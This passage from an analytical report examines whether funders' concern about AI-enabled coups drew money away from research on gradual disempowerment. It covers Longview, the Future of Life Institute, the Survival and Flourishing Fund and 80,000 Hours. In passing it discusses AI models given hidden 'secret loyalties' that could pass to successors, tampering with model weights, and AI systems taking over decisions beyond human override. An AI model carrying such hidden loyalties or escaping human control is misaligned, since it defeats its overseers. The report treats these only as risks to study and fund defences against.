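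Amodei called for a "speed limit" on the same day. His main concern, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), was that AI might soon build more powerful versions of itself without human involvement. Anthropic was delaying training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

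Forethought fears that a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. Auditors could use the 14-day waiting period to look for such a model, although Landymore does not report that Anthropic plans this. Stronger security would help against coups if it stopped insiders from altering weights as well as outsiders from copying them. Neither delay would do much about gradual disempowerment, since six weeks is short compared with the ten years a ministry might take to replace its staff.

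## Whether coup concern displaced structural concern among funders

Jan Kulveit's research group had to cut back its experiments on bargaining between AI systems because nobody was funding them. Groups like his depend on grantmakers, and a grantmaker that became more worried about coups might have less money for other work.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, is the most detailed evidence of what a funder wants. Longview, a nonprofit grantmaker, wanted to reduce the risk that AI will help a small group gain "durable control over the lives of everyone else". It expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals possible for successful projects. It also offered to support people who wanted to move into the field, usually for about three months. For example, a law professor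 could ask for money to replace some teaching with research, and a former civil servant could work out better rules for how governments buy AI.

### Sorting Longview's twelve priorities

Longview listed twelve priority areas, unranked, and said it was less likely to fund anything outside them. It didn't separate coup work from structural work, so the sorting below is this report's, and other people might sort some areas differently. Projects count as coup work if they would mainly stop some person or organisation from doing something, and as structural work if they would mainly change the conditions under which everyone acts.

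| What the work is aimed at | Longview's priority areas |
|---|---|
| Identifiable actors | Secret loyalties and tampering with AI; AI companies' policies; AI that follows the law; misuse of autonomous weapons; mass surveillance |
| Structural conditions | Political economy; building computing power in democracies |
| Both | Foundational research; monitoring events; oversight of AI in government; AI tools for citizens; training and recruiting people for the field |

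AI that follows the law addresses threats from identifiable actors because it constrains people who give unlawful orders. It would have made no difference when the minister automated the benefits ministry to save money, since those AI agents obeyed the law throughout. Oversight of AI in government could help with both versions of the ministry, since both lose the officials who could object, resign or report wrongdoing.

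Surveillance is harder to classify. Longview fears that a government could use AI to watch protesters and judges, and its suggested remedies, such as model laws and disclosure of the data that agencies buy, would restrict particular agencies. But cheap surveillance also weakens citizens against every later government, so it could go in the last row. Monitoring is in the last row because Longview wants somebody to track how governments use AI in critical functions, which might reveal a gradual loss of human control. But much of the monitoring concerns secret dealings between governments and AI companies, so it could go in the row where surveillance is now. If the two areas swapped places, the totals would stay the same.

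Computing power is borderline for a different reason. Longview wants allied democracies to share it more widely among themselves and to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals. Those rivals are identifiable, but building data centres in more countries would change how much power any single country could gain from AI, rather than stop a particular rival from taking a particular action.

Of Longview's twelve areas, five are aimed mainly at identifiable actors and two mainly at structural conditions, but seven could support some structural work. These counts are weak evidence of where the money went, because Longview did not publish a budget for each area. For example, a single $2 million grant for work on political economy would be larger than several small grants for audits combined.

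### Why coup projects may find it easier to qualify

Longview wanted each proposal to address a specific mechanism through which AI could concentrate power, or a defence against it, rather than neighbouring subjects such as existing inequality or technology policy in general. Applicants also needed to explain clearly and credibly how their work would reduce the risk or help people understand it. The best projects would produce something useful within months.

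Suppose two equally good teams apply to Longview for funding. One wants to build a test for secret loyalties. It can name the mechanism, an executive who tampers with a model, and within six months it can report how often the test detects loyalties that researchers have planted. The other team wants to study how citizens lose influence when a state stops needing their taxes. It might also publish something within six months, but its work would reduce the risk only if somebody drew the right lesson from it, turned that lesson into a bill, and persuaded a parliament to pass it while voters still had leverage. The first team would probably score better even if Longview considered both dangers equally serious.

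Longview also set the condition that excellent projects should not "merely aim to marginally advance the literature". This could be a problem for structural researchers, because almost everything on Raymond Douglas's list of projects is research. An essay on how the British aristocracy lost power might be what theorists of gradual disempowerment need, but its author would have to explain what somebody would do differently after reading it.

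The preference for speed may be less of a disadvantage. Many of Douglas's projects are small enough to show progress within weeks. Longview also said that it was open to long projects, regularly supported work that might fail, and expected many recipients to change direction as they learned. It asked applicants to look beyond the AI of mid-2026 and consider systems better than the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. An economist modeling an economy without human workers easily meets that condition.

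Longview wanted quick results partly because it thinks hard-to-reverse steps towards extreme power concentration could plausibly happen within five years. But Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that power grabs might often come at the end of a long, messy process, when the institutions that today's safeguards protect no longer matter much. If she is right, a funder in a hurry might achieve more by paying for work on the earlier stages than by paying for work on coups. However, she also thinks that slow economic changes are harder to predict and influence from here, which is a reason to leave some of them until later.

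### Cases where no human keeps power

Longview's definition requires a small group of people to end up in control, so it leaves out futures in which AI systems gradually take over important decisions and no human can overrule them. A researcher who wanted to study how culture might develop among AI systems, or what would happen if they owned most of the world's capital, would have trouble fitting the project to the request.

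An applicant could argue that the changes behind gradual disempowerment might also leave a few people in charge. 80,000 Hours says in a note to its profile of extreme power concentration that the forces that could disempower all humans could also disempower most of them and leave the rest extremely powerful. The argument is reasonable, but it gives researchers an incentive to study the outcome in which a few people gain power, even if they think it more likely that everyone loses it. The funding could then increase structural research while still drawing it away from the outcome in which everyone loses power.

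According to Hadshar, people who work on gradual disempowerment have complained to her that the line between human and AI winners is arbitrary. She partly agrees, and says she focuses on human winners to make the subject easier to analyse.

Much of gradual disempowerment fits Longview's request, especially the area on political economy. Longview invites models of mass unemployment and of governments that depend on AI revenue, data on whether these threats are appearing, and new systems of tax and redistribution. It also wants alternatives to nationalising AI development, a step a government might take after a sudden economic shock. Longview includes these topics because it thinks a society that handles them badly is more likely to end up under a despot.

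The request's area on AI tools included AI delegates that faithfully represent people, which Kulveit and colleagues also proposed. In 2026, people could therefore apply for funding to work on delegates, or on states that no longer need their citizens' taxes, although the request was about concentrated power and didn't use the term "gradual disempowerment".

Longview planned to assess proposals as they arrived, but no list of recipients appears to be public yet. Such a list would show how it applied its criteria. If most of the money went to detecting secret loyalties, the political economy area would have had little effect on what Longview funded.

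### What funders paid for before and after April 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, was funding work on concentrated power before either of the 2025 accounts appeared. Its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* offered up to $4 million, with a first review of applications in July 2024. Many of its suggested topics were structural, including income redistribution, people's agency "in a world of unvalued labour", new ways to find out what the public wants, and AI assistants loyal to individuals. The institute also warned of a future with no human in charge, but it described a rapid takeover by superintelligent AI, which is closer to the older story of AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

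The institute chose 13 projects. Two news organisations, CalMatters and The Markup, would track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Another team would build an index of how AI helps governments become more authoritarian, and two policy institutes would advise American agencies on how to weigh national security in antitrust decisions about AI. These projects concern who holds power and how institutions could limit it, and few are specifically about coups.

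One of the grants went to Formation Research, to forecast how likely AI is to leave power structures permanently fixed. Formation Research later began recruiting people to work on secret loyalties. This is the clearest sign among these recipients of a shift from a broad subject to a coup-related one, but it doesn't show that anyone moved money, since the group may have finished the forecasting project or be doing both. The Future of Life Institute also continued to fund some broader work on power in 2025. Its *2025 Grants* lists support for an initiative on AI's threats to society, including the relationship between large technology companies and governments.

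The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn on grants, asks panels of evaluators to choose among applicants. By 2024 it already had separate "freedom" and "fairness" panels alongside its main one, so the coup paper can't be the reason they exist. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) also shows how hard the money is to classify. Evaluators recommended $505,000 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including $352,000 from the freedom panel. All of it was general support, which the group could spend on scenarios about coups, scenarios about AI takeover, or overhead.

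The Survival and Flourishing Fund used the same three panels in 2025 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025) and expected to distribute $34.92 million that year (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 recommended organisations by looking at their websites, and put 86% of the money, or about $30 million, under AI. That category is too broad to show whether the fund moved money from structural work to coup safeguards between 2024 and 2025. For 2026 the fund gave its main panel $10 million to $20 million, more than either of the others. It said it hoped the main panel's grants would support freedom, fairness and many other values, so that budget could also cover work on either coups or gradual disempowerment.

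In October 2024 Coefficient Giving, a large funder then called Open Philanthropy, gave Longview $15,961,273 in general support, which it recorded under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The grant predates both accounts, but Longview could later have used some of it to run its 2026 request. Anyone who adds the two funders' spending together may therefore count the same money twice.

In a comment on Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile*, a Coefficient staff member later invited people with plans for work on power concentration to apply for career transition funding. The staff member thought the risk was at least as great as that of AI takeover, and hoped ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027. They also questioned whether the AI safety community had been right to focus more on misalignment. If Coefficient did move money to power concentration, some of it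 may therefore have come from work on misaligned AI, which has received much more attention than structural risks.

Looking only at funders concerned with extreme risks would miss what other foundations spend on AI and society. In May 2026 Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* listed several grants of $500,000, including one to the Center for Democracy and Technology for work on civil rights and civil liberties. Other grants were for holding AI's developers and users accountable for its effects on labour, climate and government. But most of these grants seem to concern harms that AI already causes or soon will, and a group that protects workers' rights now may have no plan for an economy that no longer depends on their labour.

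### Money for gradual disempowerment by name

There have been at least two public calls for proposals on power concentration under that name. Separately, Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* invited applications until 1 February 2026 from people who wanted to reduce the risk of coups or extreme power concentration. Forethought could offer them seed funding, introductions to funders and advice from its researchers, and it encouraged people to apply even without a concrete project idea.

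Grants for gradual disempowerment are harder to identify, partly because the term became widely known only with the January 2025 paper. A grant from 2024 might have funded the same work under another name, and a later one could support a university department or research group that studies several dangers. The term's absence from a list of grants is therefore weak evidence that funders neglected the subject. The name could still affect who applies, since someone who wants to study gradual disempowerment may not realise that a call for proposals on concentrated power also covers their work.

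### How 80,000 Hours changed its list

80,000 Hours' rankings can influence where researchers go as well as where donors give. 80,000 Hours discloses in its profile of gradual disempowerment that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder, so its rankings aren't fully independent of the funders already discussed.

In June 2025, two months after Forethought's paper, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list of problems. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) put gradual disempowerment among "emerging priorities", which it described as more speculative for now. 80,000 Hours had already written about gradual disempowerment, so it didn't drop it to make room for coups. The new article on power grabs covered much the same ground as an earlier entry on stable totalitarianism, which it had also listed as an emerging challenge.

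In the same update, 80,000 Hours removed three general entries: "improving institutional decision making", building the effective altruism movement, and research into global priorities. The first might be taken as a sign of displacement, since it could include work to keep governments under human control. But 80,000 Hours said that it had always been difficult to rank ways of solving problems against the problems themselves. It left the articles online and said these topics were still very important.

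Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she first wrote its entry on power grabs as a profile of AI-enabled coups, then widened it to extreme power concentration. She thought a duller title would be less politically divisive, and she had begun to care more about routes to power other than coups. The published profile covers power grabs, economic forces and the loss of people's ability to understand events. By 2026, it had therefore brought some structural routes to power into the 80,000 Hours list of core problems, while gradual disempowerment remained an emerging priority.

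80,000 Hours has not said that gradual routes are more neglected than coups. Its profile of extreme power concentration says it knows of only a few dozen people working on the problem as a whole, and even fewer full time. It does call the erosion of people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests the least studied route. But this erosion can happen because a powerful person deceives the public or because events move too fast for anyone to follow, so the remark doesn't show whether coups or gradual disempowerment get less attention.

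As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, a $4 million programme, although it said more money was available privately. This was presumably the Future of Life Institute's programme, whose call for proposals predated the coup paper and included many structural topics.

### New money or moved money

Suppose Longview gives $1 million to a team that detects secret loyalties. If the donor would otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated to AI, the grant brings new money to the field. If Longview would otherwise have funded research on misaligned AI, the grant displaces that research but not structural work. Concern about coups displaces structural concern only if the money would otherwise have gone to a project like Kulveit's bargaining experiments. The entry in a list of grants would look the same in all three cases.

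A funder that wants to spend more on coups has some reason not to take the money from structural work. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that power concentration is so much more neglected than preventing human extinction that it could be a hundredth as important and still be a competitive use of extra effort. By the same reasoning, the funder should take the money from its largest and least neglected programmes. But funders don't always reason this way, and a small programme with few defenders can be easier to cut.

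Funders announced some money for structural work after April 2025. Anthropic's $200 million for research on AI's economic effects is several times larger than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole 2025 round, and Longview invited work on political economy. Structural work therefore probably didn't lose funding everywhere. But a funder could still have turned down a structural project in favour of a coup project, and lists of successful applicants wouldn't show it.

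Longview could help settle this for its own round by publishing how many proposals it received in each area, how it scored them, and why it rejected the best unsuccessful ones. It would be especially useful to know whether good structural proposals failed because they couldn't promise results within months. Donors would also have to say what they would have funded without Longview's request. Private grants would not be publicly known unless their funders disclosed them.

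Researchers may be scarcer than money. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a forum post, lists only three organisations as doing much of the work: Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, the author's own. In a field this small, a few researchers changing subjects could matter more than a large grant. Longview's career funding was open to economists, former soldiers, civil servants and journalists. If it attracted people who would otherwise have stayed in those professions, it enlarged the field without taking anyone away from gradual disempowerment.
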